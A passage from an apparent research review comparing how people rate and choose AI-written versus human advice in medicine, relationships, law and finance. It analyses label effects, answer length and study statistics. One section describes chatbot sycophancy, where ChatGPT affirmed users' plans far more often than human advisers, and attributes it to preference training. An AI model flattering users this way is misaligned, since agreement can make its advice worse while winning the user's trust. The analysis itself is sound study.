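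### When readers supply their own label

Readers who see no label may still guess who wrote the advice. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, studied such guesses among 43 licensed mental health clinicians in Sweden. They took six reader questions from a newspaper advice column, each with its published answer by a psychologist, psychotherapist or psychiatrist. GPT-4 answered the same questions, with 20 other columns to draw on, and the researchers removed obvious signs of AI writing such as bullet points. Each clinician judged one to six pairs of answers, 104 in total.

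On five-point scales, the clinicians rated GPT-4's answers higher for emotional empathy, or sharing the person's feelings (3.45 against 3.05), and for motivational empathy, or wanting to help (3.66 against 3.27). Their ratings of scientific quality did not differ significantly. Franke Föyen and colleagues report that the clinicians preferred the advice that GPT-4 had actually written. But the clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 93.55% of the time they preferred the answer they believed an expert had written.

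These results fit together if the clinicians preferred GPT-4's answers only slightly. Suppose they attributed one answer in each pair to an expert and were right 45% of the time, so that they mistook GPT-4's answer for the expert's in the other 55% of pairs. If they preferred the answer they attributed to the expert 93.55% of the time, they would have chosen GPT-4's answer in about 54% of pairs. With 104 pairs, that is too close to an even split to tell apart from one. The published test of the preference (p = 0.002) comes from a model that also includes the guesses, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 won by a wide margin.

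The researchers had planned for 64 raters to compare scores and more than 95 to compare preferences, but they ran out of time and money before recruiting that many. One person wrote four of the six expert answers. The paper's abstract presents the 93.55% as a share of participants, but no whole number out of 43 gives that figure. It fits 87 out of 93 comparisons, so it probably counts pairs of answers, many of them judged by the same people.

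#### Does the guess affect the rating?

The clinicians may have liked an answer because they thought an expert had written it, or thought an expert had written it because they liked it. Or some quality of the text, such as warmth, may have led them both to like it and to attribute it to a person. All three would produce the same strong link between guesses and preferences. Because researchers can't assign guesses at random, as they can labels, the 93.55% doesn't measure how much a belief about the author changes a reader's opinion.

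Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, found a similar link among 830 Americans. Thirteen therapists and GPT-4 wrote replies to 18 short scenarios from couple therapy, and a vote among experts or members of the research team selected the best reply from each side. For each scenario, participants read one reply, rated it on five statements and then guessed its author. The average ratings, out of 35, were:

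| | Readers guessed "therapist" | Readers guessed "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| A therapist wrote it | 28.80 | 22.74 |

ChatGPT's replies scored higher whichever author people guessed, but scores differed more by guessed author than by actual author. Hatch and colleagues suggest that this may reflect "technophobia" towards ChatGPT as a therapist. The order of the questions allows a simpler explanation. People rated each reply on five statements before guessing who wrote it. One statement was that the reply was something a good therapist would say, and anyone who had just disagreed with that had a reason to guess ChatGPT.

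Experiments with random labels give some idea of how much belief about the author alone affects ratings. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment on medical answers, changing the label moved empathy ratings about a third as much as changing the text. In Hatch and colleagues' results, the difference between guesses is at least one and a half times the difference between texts. The clinicians' ratings of emotional empathy differed by 1.70 points out of 5 depending on who they thought had written the text (4.12 against 2.42), while Festor and colleagues' random labels changed a similar rating by 0.33. This comparison is rough because the raters and texts were different, but it suggests that belief about the author explains only a small part of the clinicians' preference.

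Readers' explanations also suggest that their guesses about who wrote a reply follow their opinions of it. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) asked people why they thought a person or an AI had written a piece of health advice. Many treated emotion and personal attention as signs of a human author. One person who mistook an AI reply for a human's explained that it "seemed to be responsive to the patient's concerns", which is also a reason to rate a reply highly.

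### How often do readers recognise a model's advice?

Guesses about who wrote an answer are often little better than chance, but accuracy varies considerably between experiments. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, gave 392 Americans ten patients' questions, each with a reply from a doctor or from ChatGPT. Participants knew that five of the ten replies came from ChatGPT, and earned a bonus for guessing correctly. Aharoni and colleagues used an easier format, showing both answers side by side after telling participants that a computer had written one.

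| Study | Texts | Readers | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and one doctor, 10 questions | 392 adults | 65% |
| Shulman and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and physicians on Reddit, 6 questions | 252 adults | 47% on diabetes, 67% on back pain |
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 and students, 10 pairs | 286 adults | 71% |
| Hatch and colleagues | GPT-4 and therapists, 18 scenarios | 830 adults | 54% |
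| Franke Föyen and colleagues | GPT-4 and newspaper experts, 6 questions | 43 clinicians | 45% |

How well readers guess depends at least as much on the text as on the reader. In Nov and colleagues' experiment, readers guessed correctly 49% of the time on one question and 85.7% on another. Shulman and colleagues had only three questions about each condition, so the gap between diabetes and back pain could come from a few unusually warm or stilted replies. Readers commented on the emotion in the AI's diabetes advice 29 times, but only once on the emotion in its back pain advice.

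Neither personal experience of the condition nor brief training improved accuracy in that study. The training consisted of three practice replies with feedback and notes on patterns in the AI's replies, such as repeating details from the question. Regular use of language models may help more. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%, but people who used these models daily for writing were very good at recognising AI-written non-fiction. Aharoni and colleagues found no link between accuracy and recent use, but few of their participants used the models much. All five experiments in the table tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they don't show how well readers can now recognise text from current models.

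#### Recognised and still preferred

Readers can prefer a model's writing and also be able to recognise it. Aharoni and colleagues' participants preferred GPT-4's answers and later identified most of them correctly. The researchers suggest that the quality of the answers may have revealed their source, along with their length and choice of words. If so, readers can guess that a machine wrote a text because they think it is good, the opposite of what the clinicians did. But these participants stated their preferences before anyone mentioned AI, so the study does not show that people still prefer an answer once they recognise it as a model's. Kumar and colleagues likewise asked their raters to mark suspected AI replies only after ranking them. Schneiders and colleagues found that lay people could tell a model's legal advice from a lawyer's more often than chance, but tested this in a separate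 experiment from the ones in which people favoured the model's advice.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) recorded both which advert people chose and which one they thought was AI-written. People chose the AI's advert in 473 of 800 cases, and in 235 of those (49.7%) they had correctly identified it as AI-written. In another 95 cases, they chose a human advert that they thought was the AI's. So 41% of choices went to an advert that the chooser believed a machine had written, compared with about 6% for the Swedish clinicians. An advert requires much less trust than psychological advice does, and the clinicians were also judging work in their own profession.

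## Which features of the text do raters reward, and how do they weigh against the label?

In an experiment on medical answers, Ruben and colleagues varied the text and the label separately, so the two effects can be compared directly. On average, ChatGPT's text raised empathy ratings by 1.02 points out of 5, and the physician label raised them by 0.30.

The effects of the text and the label add up. Physicians' answers labelled as a chatbot's scored lowest, at 2.33. Adding 1.02 for ChatGPT's text and 0.30 for the physician label gives 3.65, the score of ChatGPT's answers under the physician label. The data show no sign of an interaction, in which the label matters more for one kind of text than for the other. An interaction would have made the sum differ from the actual score.

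Participants also rated the answers in four other ways, with similar results:

| Rating out of 5 | Gain from ChatGPT's text | Gain from the physician label |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Quality of the information | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Trust in the answer | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Wanting a doctor to answer like this | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| How good the answer was | 0.99 | 0.28 |

The ratio of the label's effect to the text's effect was largest for trust and smallest for information quality. This is plausible because trust depends on who is speaking, but nobody tested whether these ratios really differ.

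### Missing participants and large effect sizes

Ruben and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, which included naming the stated author. This left about twice as many people under the physician label as under the chatbot label. If the four groups started out the same size, the researchers kept almost 80% of the people told that the author was a physician and less than 40% of those told it was a chatbot.

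The instructions may explain this. They described the question as coming from the Reddit forum AskDocs, so anyone who skimmed them would probably guess that a doctor had replied. People who guessed this would pass the check only under the physician label, so the physician-label groups may include more people who never noticed the label.

The filtering casts more doubt on the label's effect than on the text's. Groups that read different texts under the same label ended up about the same size, so the text's effect of 1.02 points is fairly reliable. The label's effect of 0.30 points comes from comparing a heavily filtered group with a lightly filtered one, and careful readers may give different ratings for reasons unrelated to AI.

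The published effect sizes also need some interpretation. Ruben and colleagues report partial eta squared, the variation due to one factor as a share of that variation plus whatever the analysis leaves unexplained. It was 0.60 for the text and 0.17 for the label, and by convention anything above 0.14 is large. But they calculated it from the average rating for each question:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F}{F + df_{\text{error}}} = \frac{89.38}{89.38 + 59} = 0.60$$

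Here F is the test statistic for the text, and 59 is the degrees of freedom. Averaging the ratings first inflates the result, as it does with Cohen's d. If individual ratings of the same kind of answer had a standard deviation of 1.2, an invented but plausible figure, the text would explain about 15% of the variation between individual ratings and the label about 1.5%. The label's Cohen's d would be 0.30/1.2, or 0.25, which is a small effect and close to the 0.27 that Reis and colleagues found for empathy with a different set of medical texts.

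The paper's direct comparison of the two kinds of text shows a smaller lead for ChatGPT in empathy, 0.65 points. The averages in this comparison are close to those for the truthfully labelled answers, so it may have left out the mislabelled ones. If so, 0.65 understates the advantage of ChatGPT's text, because the AI label lowered its ratings.

### Attentive and unhurried answers

To find out what was different about the texts, Ruben and colleagues had 11 trained students code each answer for 13 features, on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Five or six students coded each answer without knowing that any came from a chatbot. The average scores for some of the features were:

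| | ChatGPT | Physicians | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraged follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Validated the patient's feelings | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassured the patient | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

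Averaging again inflates the values of d, but their order is still informative. ChatGPT's answers contained more comforting language than the physicians', but the difference was larger in how attentive, organised and unhurried the answers seemed. Both used equal amounts of medical jargon.

Ruben and colleagues then grouped features that tended to occur together and tested how well the groups predicted empathy ratings. Physicians' answers scored higher when they were warmer and better structured. The groups explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for physicians' answers but only 22% for ChatGPT's, possibly because ChatGPT's answers were more alike, which would leave less for the features to explain.

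These are correlations across 65 questions. The researchers did not test whether adding validation to a curt answer, or removing it from a warm one, changed the ratings. Their list also left out whether the reply dealt with what the patient had asked, and a reply can have most of the features in the table without doing so. One 28-year-old with a possible narrowing of the aorta was terrified after reading that people not treated as infants live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure describes people who never get treatment. ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and recommended seeing a cardiologist, but never mentioned the figure.

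#### Understanding, validation and care

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked raters directly about warmth. The texts were replies to people describing a good or bad experience, which is closer to emotional support than to advice. In the third of four experiments, 247 people compared GPT-4's replies with those of trained volunteers from a crisis line. Without labels, raters preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time and rated it 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale. With truthful labels, they preferred it 62% of the time, and its lead in compassion fell by more than half, to 0.38 points.

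In the fourth experiment, 58 people saw labelled replies and also rated how much each one expressed understanding, validation and care. GPT-4 led by 0.24 points on understanding, 0.30 on validation and 0.55 on care. In a statistical model, these ratings accounted for between 0.18 and 0.39 points of GPT-4's half-point lead in compassion.

That doesn't establish that the three qualities caused the lead, because the same people gave all the ratings, and anyone who liked a reply would probably rate it higher on everything. A more useful clue is that GPT-4's advantage was larger for bad experiences than for good ones in all four experiments. If people preferred its replies only for their fluency, the advantage should be about the same for a promotion as for a bereavement.

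### Is it just length?

Length could explain much of this. On AskDocs, ChatGPT wrote about four times as many words as the physicians, and a 17-word reply has little room for validation, structure and advice about follow-up. "Not hurried" may mean little more than "long". *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer responses tended to get higher ratings for compassion.

The best evidence on this point comes from a study that limited the length of the chatbots' answers. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) took 200 cancer questions from AskDocs and told three chatbots to keep their answers to 125 words, the physicians' average. Six cancer specialists, all co-authors, rated the unlabelled answers, with three specialists rating each one.

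| | Average words | Quality out of 5 | Empathy out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 3.62 |

Claude's answers did not keep to the length limit, which makes its scores hard to use. The two GPT models nearly kept to the limit and still scored higher than the physicians, so length can't fully explain their advantage.

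Length may still account for a large part of the lead, though. In the original AskDocs comparison by Ayers and colleagues, where the physicians averaged 52 words, GPT-3.5 led by 0.87 points for quality and 1.50 for empathy. Here the same model led by 0.25 and 0.74. The questions and raters were different, so we can't attribute the drop to length alone, but we would expect a drop of this size if length accounted for about half of the lead in empathy and a larger share of the lead in quality.

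Matching the average lengths also leaves many individual pairs unmatched. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of at least 80 words for the physicians' replies and roughly 10 for GPT-4's, so many physicians' replies must have been far shorter than the GPT-4 answers to the same questions. A stricter test would match the length of each chatbot answer to that of the physician's reply it is compared with.

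Two comparisons mentioned earlier, both outside medicine, suggest that length is not the main reason people prefer advice from language models. Readers still preferred ChatGPT to newspaper columnists when Howe and colleagues had it match the length of the columnists' answers. In the other comparison, people were more willing to act on GPT-4o's legal advice than on lawyers' advice, even though the lawyers' answers were longer.

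#### Brief answers about breast reconstruction

In *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions* (Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT gave both normal and brief answers to ten questions that patients had sent electronically. Plastic surgeons and other clinicians answered the same questions, and medical students rated the answers for empathy. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2.9 out of 5 and the clinicians' averaged 2.0. But according to Howcroft and colleagues, ChatGPT's brief answers alone did not score significantly higher than the clinicians' (p = 0.125).

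This result is weak evidence, though it is often the one people want when they suspect that chatbots win by writing more. Of the study's 80 answers, about 20 were brief ones from ChatGPT and 40 came from clinicians. With ratings this spread out, the brief answers would have needed a lead of nearly half a point to reach significance, so the test could have missed a real lead of a few tenths of a point.

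The result itself is also in doubt. A conference abstract by Soroudi reports that the brief answers scored significantly higher (p < 0.001). But its averages for the brief answers, 2.875 against 2.013, are the same as those it gives for all of ChatGPT's answers, so somebody may have copied the wrong line. The abstract of the journal article gives no empathy result for brief answers.

#### Long enough

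Extra words may help mainly when an answer is too short. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, asked 30 people to rate replies to Stanford patients' messages. The AI's replies were nearly six times as long as the clinicians' (1,471 characters against 254) and were rated more satisfying (3.96 against 3.05 out of 5). Longer replies from clinicians got higher ratings (standardised coefficient 0.23), but the link was weaker for the AI's replies and could be chance (0.10), perhaps because readers want a complete answer and stop caring about length once they have one. The difference between the two coefficients could also be chance, so the study is only weak evidence that length matters less in longer replies.

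Patients in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the model's 3.4. Although the patients found the model's answers slightly too long, they rated them as more complete (4.5 against 3.4) and more empathetic (4.1 against 3.2), so they evidently weren't rewarding length for its own sake.

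A short reply is sometimes better medical practice. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, physicians often replied first with questions like those a doctor asks before making a diagnosis, while the chatbots usually listed possible explanations straight away. A rater who scores a single message for completeness will favour the list, even if the questions would have led to better advice. Ruben and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding replies that asked for more information.

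### The same advice in three styles

Real answers from chatbots and doctors often differ in what they recommend, as well as in length and manner. Kapadia and colleagues removed the difference in recommendations by presenting the same financial advice in three styles. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the financial planner's was structured and built around principles, and the forum's was informal and drew on experience.

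When the advice had no label, readers rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of ten measures, with effect sizes (d) between 0.27 and 0.60. The largest difference was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation. Readers also found advice in the planner's style clearer and less likely to mislead, and they were more willing to follow it. The two exceptions were how well the advice acknowledged risks and how knowledgeable its source seemed.

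Readers found the forum style easier to read than the AI style (d = 0.43) and a better fit (d = 0.28), but thought its source knew less (d = 0.35). A friendly voice seems to make a writer less authoritative to readers, at least in advice about money.

The researchers wrote the planner's version themselves, so the experiment compares styles and doesn't show how a model's actual output compares with a planner's. Its result therefore need not contradict the many experiments in which models beat humans. A chatbot can write like a planner if asked, and many chatbots sound warmer than the neutral, analytical style tested here. The three styles also differ in tone, framing, structure and reasoning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Structure is a plausible explanation, since it also distinguished ChatGPT's medical answers from the physicians'.

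Falsely labelling the AI-style advice as human also raised its ratings, by d = 0.42 for both fit and overall quality. But the true AI label raised the fit rating by almost as much, so most of the gain in fit can't come from hiding that an AI wrote the advice. Harsh judges in the unlabelled group affect the style results less, because every participant read all three styles.

### Advice that sounds right

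The content of advice can matter as much as its style. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 American adults the same health advice under three labels: a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants read about someone trying to lower their cholesterol and someone with chest discomfort. Half read advice that most people would expect, such as cutting down on saturated fat or going to the emergency room. The other half read accurate but surprising advice, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates, or treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

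| | Credibility (1 to 5) | Should the person follow it? (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Expected advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Surprising advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Raters scored the human nurse's credibility an average of 0.36 points higher than that of the two AI sources, and they scored expected advice 0.34 points higher than surprising advice, so the source and the content mattered about equally. When raters judged whether the person should follow the advice, the content mattered nearly twice as much as the source (0.28 against 0.15). Only this second result supports Landrum and colleagues' conclusion that the message outweighs the source.

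The content mattered more when the stakes were higher. Surprising advice was rated 0.20 points less credible in the cholesterol scenario and 0.48 points less credible in the chest-pain scenario, regardless of who was said to have given it. In an interview for Dolan's *People trust human nurses more than AI* (2026), Landrum called the preference for expected advice "a clear example of confirmation bias". Bias may explain some of this preference, but caution explains the chest-pain result at least as well. An unnecessary trip to the emergency room wastes an evening and some money, but mistaking a heart attack for heartburn can kill, so a reader who can't check the advice has good reason to want more evidence before staying at home.

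In a third scenario, about freezing eggs, the researchers changed the values behind the advice. Readers found advice that prioritised starting a family less credible than neutral advice (3.06 against 3.42), again regardless of the source. They did not rate the advice higher when the AI was called a specialised nurse instead of ChatGPT.

The label affected opinions of the adviser more than opinions of the advice. Participants rated the human nurse's competence at 5.6 out of 7 and the AI nurse's at 4.82 (d = 0.58), while the difference in the credibility of their advice corresponds to a d of roughly 0.35. This fits Böhm and colleagues' evidence that labels affect the author's reputation more than how people receive the text. In an exploratory analysis, people who were sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent than other people did (r = 0.18), but they did not rate ChatGPT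 higher.

#### How far the label can be outweighed

In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the text affected empathy ratings over three times as much as the label did. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, it affected ratings of the quality of relationship advice about two and a half times as much. In the nurse experiment, text and label affected credibility ratings about equally. These ratios depend on which texts the researchers chose, so they don't measure a general trade-off between text and label. Ruben and colleagues compared ChatGPT's full answers with hurried forum replies, so the text could have a large effect. If they had used two careful answers of equal length, the text's effect would probably have been smaller, and the same 0.30-point label effect might have decided which answer people rated higher.

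The label's prominence also matters, because a reader who overlooks it can judge the advice only by its text. Landrum and colleagues removed participants as soon as they failed a check asking them to name the source, so the results describe people who knew who was supposed to be advising them.

### Did models learn these features from raters?

Chatbots may write in ways that raters like because their makers train them on raters' choices. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. The company trains a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

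$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two otherwise similar answers 57% of the time. The reward model learns to score the warmer answer about 0.28 higher, because a difference of 0.28 corresponds to a 57% probability of being chosen. The chatbot can then get the extra 0.28 on every answer by being warm. A slight preference among raters could therefore make the chatbot consistently warm, and the same could happen with length, structure or agreement.

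The evidence is best for agreement. In their review of earlier research, Kumar and colleagues attribute the sycophancy of models such as GPT-4 to human evaluators preferring answers that match their own views. The donation chats studied by Maier and colleagues fit this account. ChatGPT affirmed the other person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants who found their adviser more agreeable also found it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both human advisers and ChatGPT. People seem to take agreement as a sign of good faith, even though it can make advice worse.

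ChatGPT was also more likely than the human advisers to give reasons for its recommendation (odds ratio 9.95) and facts about the charity (odds ratio 3.77), which have little to do with flattery. Any of these differences could have raised its ratings, and the researchers did not vary them separately.

For warmth and structure, the link to preference training is conjecture. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* offers another untested explanation, that models learned empathetic language from the human conversations in their training data and are not limited by fatigue or lack of time. Both could be true if models learn the phrases from human writing and preference training makes those phrases more frequent. In 2020, the T5 model trained on Reddit advice usually lost to the top human reply, so human writing alone was evidently not enough then, but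 that model was also much less capable than later ones. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare answers from the same model before and after preference training, at the same length and without labels.

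## Whom do people choose to ask before they have seen any advice?

People choosing an adviser before they have seen any advice can judge only by the kind of adviser and a general idea of what it can do. In the experiments on medical and relationship advice, attentive writing raised ratings more than a human label did, but a chatbot's writing can't influence people who haven't consulted it yet.

People also choose whom to ask for reasons other than the quality of a letter. They may turn to a friend or a doctor because they want follow-up questions or somebody to hold responsible if things go badly, or to a chatbot because they want a free answer at midnight. Any of these reasons could have affected the ethics experiment by Meincke and colleagues, in which people choosing in advance picked the AI in only 27.4% of cases.

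### From software to relationships

In Study 1 of *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey asked 283 people whether they would rather ask a human or an AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for advice on ten topics. Participants answered on a slider, which the researchers randomly reversed for some of them so its layout would not favour either side. In the table, 0 is the strongest preference for AI, 100 the strongest preference for a human, and 50 no preference.

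| Topic | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and software | 46.08 | 26.41 |
| Cooking and recipes | 54.42 | 28.56 |
| Travel | 57.37 | 26.35 |
| Entertainment | 59.34 | 27.06 |
| Finance | 63.08 | 27.57 |
| Health and wellness | 65.07 | 26.34 |
| Legal questions | 65.98 | 29.41 |
| Career and education | 66.15 | 25.35 |
| Personal development | 70.62 | 25.14 |
| Dating and relationships | 80.61 | 23.20 |

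People leaned towards AI only on technology, and that result is weak because a p-value of 0.013 is not very surprising when researchers test ten topics. The preference for humans on relationships is far too large to be due to chance.

The average across all ten topics was 62.87. The published d of 0.74 is based on the spread of each person's average over those topics. Using the spread of individual answers (28.01) instead gives 0.46, which is a better guide to how strongly people feel about a single topic. People also disagreed a lot, as the large standard deviations show. Many participants must have wanted a human's help with software, and many others must have preferred to ask a machine about money.

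These preferences are a poor guide to how people rate advice when they don't know the source. Osborne and Bailey chose relationships for their later studies because people were least willing to ask an AI about them. Readers who didn't know the source then rated ChatGPT's dating advice above other people's. Legal questions scored 65.98 on the slider, yet lay readers in Schneiders and colleagues' experiments were slightly more confident about acting on GPT-4o's unlabelled advice than on the lawyers'. Since different people took part in each experiment, we can't tell how many individuals would choose to ask a person but favour the AI's advice when it is unlabelled.

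The slider also didn't define the human adviser. On a legal question, "a human" could mean a solicitor or a relative, and the question left out cost and waiting time. That may be why people's stated preferences don't match their habits. Finance scored 13 points towards the human side, but more than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked generative AI for financial advice, according to the MIT Sloan figures cited at the start. Some of them may prefer a financial planner but be unable to afford one.

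### Ability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, offers an explanation of why the choice depends on the topic. Under its "capability–personalization framework", people should prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for treatment tailored to the individual. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, stresses in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions are necessary.

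People on average preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as examples. In all other contexts, people on average preferred humans (d = −0.50, interval −0.63 to −0.37).

The supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation* breaks the results down further. After the researchers removed eight outliers, the average effects were as follows, with positive numbers meaning a preference for AI:

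| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Perceived ability strongly affected preferences on impersonal tasks but hardly affected them on tasks that called for personal treatment. If chatbots follow the same pattern, people will become more willing to ask them about software and travel as models improve, but not about their marriages.

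Emotion seems to matter less than the need for personal treatment. When the researchers sorted the studies by AI's ability and by how emotional the context was, people showed no clear preference between AI and humans in emotional contexts where AI seemed capable (d = 0.18, interval −0.08 to 0.43). That result comes from only 20 samples, so the true effect could be a moderate preference for AI or a slight one for humans.

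The framework is also less precise than its averages suggest. Coders, rather than the participants in the original studies, rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task needed personal treatment, so the meta-analysis relates one group's impressions to another group's preferences. Individual results also varied widely. In the contexts that most favoured AI, the 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so such a study could still find a slight preference for humans.

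#### How much of this concerns language models?

None of the studies tested ChatGPT or its successors. The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Many are about self-driving cars, restaurant robots, hiring software or programs that write news stories. The meta-analysis also includes the papers by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues, in which the advice was a number.

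This gap is serious, particularly for personal treatment. A statistical formula gives the same answer to everyone with the same data, whereas a chatbot can respond to whatever details a person types. In the studies by Kumar and colleagues and by Ruben and colleagues, the models' replies seemed more personal than those of Reddit commenters and physicians. People who have never asked a chatbot about a problem of their own may therefore expect a less personal reply than they would get.

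The framework does fit one experiment with a language model, though the task was impersonal. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a partly machine-written news article a human had written, with advice from GPT-4, their peers or linguistic experts. They relied more on both GPT-4 and the experts than on their peers, so the result for GPT-4 may reflect low confidence in fellow students as much as confidence in the machine. The experiment also measured how far people used advice they had already received, not whom they would have asked.

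The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect choices to favour AI less than ratings do. The preference for AI was weaker in studies that measured behaviour than in those that measured attitudes, and weaker when the same people judged both kinds of adviser than when each participant saw only one. Choosing an adviser is a behaviour, and it requires people to consider both options.

### Taking advice or judging it

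Another meta-analysis, *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking* by Jin, Yang and colleagues, attributes the difference to the person's role. It appeared in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing* special issue on generative AI and is the source of the earlier finding that people making a decision generally prefer human advice, while bystanders judging content show no significant preference. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance.

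In an example from the American Marketing Association, people are more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommends, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it.

Most participants in the blind tests were bystanders in this sense. They read about a stranger's rash or family quarrel and did not have to live with the outcome, which could help explain why people rate models' advice highly but still choose human advisers. But the evidence for this explanation is limited. The Association's summary describes bystanders as seeing AI advice as "equally valid", but a non-significant difference can't establish that. The pooled studies may also have differed in topic and type of adviser, not just in the participants' role.

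Personal relevance alone did not have a clear effect in the experiments by Böhm and colleagues. People rated the relevance of their goal at 6.42 out of 7 when they chose it themselves (Study 2a) and 5.18 when it was assigned at random (Study 2b), but the AI label did not significantly reduce their intention to follow the advice in either study. In Study 2b, the researchers also tested whether the label lowered the author's competence rating more when the goal was more relevant, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.2). All these people had already read the advice, which may have reassured them, whereas people choosing an adviser in advance have no advice to read.

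### Embarrassing problems

People sometimes prefer to ask an AI mainly because no human is involved. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. Participants generally thought human advisers more competent than AI ones. Even when the two were described as equally competent, most still preferred the human and would pay more for the service.

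Embarrassment reversed this preference in an experiment where 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt. The cause was either outside their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, or embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most people wanted to explain the problem to a human, except when the cause was embarrassing.

Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing a secret was and how competent independent experts had said the advisers were. People would choose the AI if the secret was embarrassing enough, such as being caught overstating their professional qualifications, or if the AI seemed skilled enough. This is better evidence that ability matters than the meta-analysis provides, because the researchers changed how competent the advisers appeared instead of relying on coders' impressions of different tasks.

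So and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between an adviser's competence and the risk of social judgement. Together, the two predicted whether people would disclose a problem better than either did alone. Under this account, a chatbot can attract a client even if it seems less skilled than a human, as long as the client's fear of judgement outweighs the difference in skill.

The first two experiments used imaginary problems, and people may be bolder about an imaginary debt than a real one. In the third, participants described a real embarrassing problem with money or technology to a human or an AI adviser, and were paid more for disclosing more. They justified their behaviour 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI. This suggests that they felt less need to defend themselves to an AI, but they didn't necessarily give it better information, because a justification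 can contain facts an adviser needs, such as that the spending began after a divorce.

It is uncertain whether shame would have the same effect on relationship problems. The experiments covered finance, technology, medicine and careers, and people's answers on Osborne and Bailey's slider showed a much stronger preference for humans on relationships than on any of those topics. People also used the slider to rate whole topics, which include both ordinary and shameful problems, so the averages can't show how a person would choose in a particular case.

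A chatbot loses its appeal if clients worry that a human will eventually see what they disclosed, So told Vereckey.

### Learning who wrote good advice

People's expectations may change once they have read a chatbot's advice and know where it came from. Böhm and colleagues tested this in Study 3 with 1,004 Americans. Each participant read two recommendations for tackling fake news, one by a human expert and one by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and rated them without knowing who had written which. On average, participants rated ChatGPT's recommendation 5.42 out of 7 and the expert's 5.01.

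The researchers then told half the participants who had written each text. Finally, all participants chose either a human expert or an AI to advise them on a different problem (global warming, pandemic preparedness or helping refugees), before seeing any of that advice. Of those told who had written the texts, 32% chose the AI, compared with 23% of the others.

The paper describes the first group as about 1.6 times more likely to choose the AI, but 1.59 is the odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 1.4. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is roughly 1.2 to 2.1, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance but could be quite small.

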